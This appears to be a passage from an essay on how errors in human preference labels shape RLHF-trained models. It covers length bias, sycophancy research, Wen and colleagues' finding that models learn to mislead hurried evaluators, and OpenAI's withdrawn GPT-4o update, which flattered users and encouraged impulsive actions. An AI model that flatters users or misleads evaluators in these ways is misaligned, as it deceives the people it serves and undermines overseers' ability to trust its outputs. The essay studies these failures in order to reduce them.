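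Filtering looks more successful in Djuhera and colleagues' study, but most of the improvement came after they also rebalanced the tasks. From five public datasets, they kept pairs with well-written prompts and labels that matched an independent reward model's scores. A Llama model trained on this selection averaged 54.2 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for the best single dataset, which was much larger. To rebalance the tasks, they then added 17,000 more math and code pairs and 3,000 instruction-following pairs, and the average rose to 56.0.

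A developer can also correct labels instead of deleting them. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed labels that a model disputed, 25% in Anthropic's dataset and 20% in OpenAI's Reddit data. Models trained on the changed labels improved more than those trained on the originals. This suggests that even OpenAI's closely managed annotators made many correctable mistakes. However, the changes also moved the labels toward the model's own preferences, and a judge with similar preferences would rate that as an improvement.

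Choosing labels by how much annotators agree also changes which qualities a reward model learns. Gooding and Mansoor compared their reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The model trained on the highest-agreement comparisons matched the experts best on factual consistency, while the one trained on a mixture of agreement levels matched them best on coherence and relevance. The mixed-agreement model also did best when they used the reward models to train a small summarizer. That result is weaker evidence, since they graded the summaries by word overlap with a reference text, a measure that Stiennon and colleagues had found matches annotators' choices only 50% to 57% of the time.

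### Biases that training makes stronger

A reward model can amplify a bias in human preferences before reinforcement learning begins. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. The reward model was therefore more biased toward length than people were, even though the researchers had managed the annotators closely. The finished model wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of its advantage over a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

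Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is the best-studied case. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning increases it when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. The paper traces such scores to annotators who favor agreement, citing a 2024 analysis in which Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

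Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor sycophantic answers, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. The experiment doesn't show where the reward models' bias came from, because it did not vary the annotators.

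There is less direct evidence that annotators reward confidence. It includes Anthropic's 2022 reward model, which sometimes favored polished but misleading answers, and an anecdote from Wu's study. In that study, 50 people on Prolific chose between answers and then explained some of their choices, but the website sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. One participant picked a cautious explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it confidently described Lucifer as a planet. The anecdote is little evidence of how common the bias is, but the missed swaps suggest that asking annotators to justify their choices is a weak check.

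When reviewers are short of time, training can favor wrong answers that look right. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, 30 obviously wrong ones and 10 persuasive wrong ones, and a hurried reviewer approves everything except the obvious mistakes. If training eliminates the obvious mistakes and keeps the other answers in the same proportions, the share of right answers rises from 60% to 86%. But approval rises from 70% to 100%, and the reviewer misses every remaining mistake. Wu cites a study by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators in this way. Giving annotators more time might prevent this, as labor researchers would expect, but only if they use it to check facts.

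### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users were unpaid and judged answers to their own questions.

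OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse. It had similarly written in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but even ratings from that many people can't cancel out a liking for praise that they share. Filtering out inattentive users wouldn't remove this bias either, because careful readers can enjoy flattery too.

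As in OpenAI's 2019 project, one of the tests of the finished model had the same weakness as the training signal. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

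The case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. It also doesn't show that paid annotators would have done better. The testers' doubts are modest evidence that people who know the developer's standard can notice what users miss, although those doubts were about tone and style rather than sycophancy itself.

### Which errors can each labor arrangement reduce?

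Crowd platforms are best suited to dealing with random errors, because they supply many judgments cheaply. Both the formula and the experiments support this. A varied crowd might also dilute a bias that only some groups hold, but not one that most people share.

A vendor's reviewers should reduce random errors by catching slips and careless work. Tight deadlines could add systematic errors if they push annotators toward the same shortcuts. Both points are conjecture, since Meta's remark that different vendors' data produced different models does not show which errors caused the differences.

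Direct management is the best-supported way to reduce systematic errors. In the Reddit project, OpenAI's annotators no longer favored copied text more than the researchers did. But researchers have to recognize a bias before they can coach annotators against it. There seems to be no published test of whether coached annotators are less easily swayed by flattery or confidence.

Some remedies don't depend on who employs the annotators. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with a user's false belief, though this requires a reliable way to detect such answers. They also conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic models than independent annotators do, because they reward answers that share their misconceptions. ChatGPT's users judged answers to their own prompts, as did Anthropic's paid annotators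 in 2022. A developer could test the conjecture by having the prompt writers and other annotators from the same source judge the same pairs of answers. If the writers more often choose answers that agree with them, having annotators exchange prompts would be an inexpensive way to reduce the bias.
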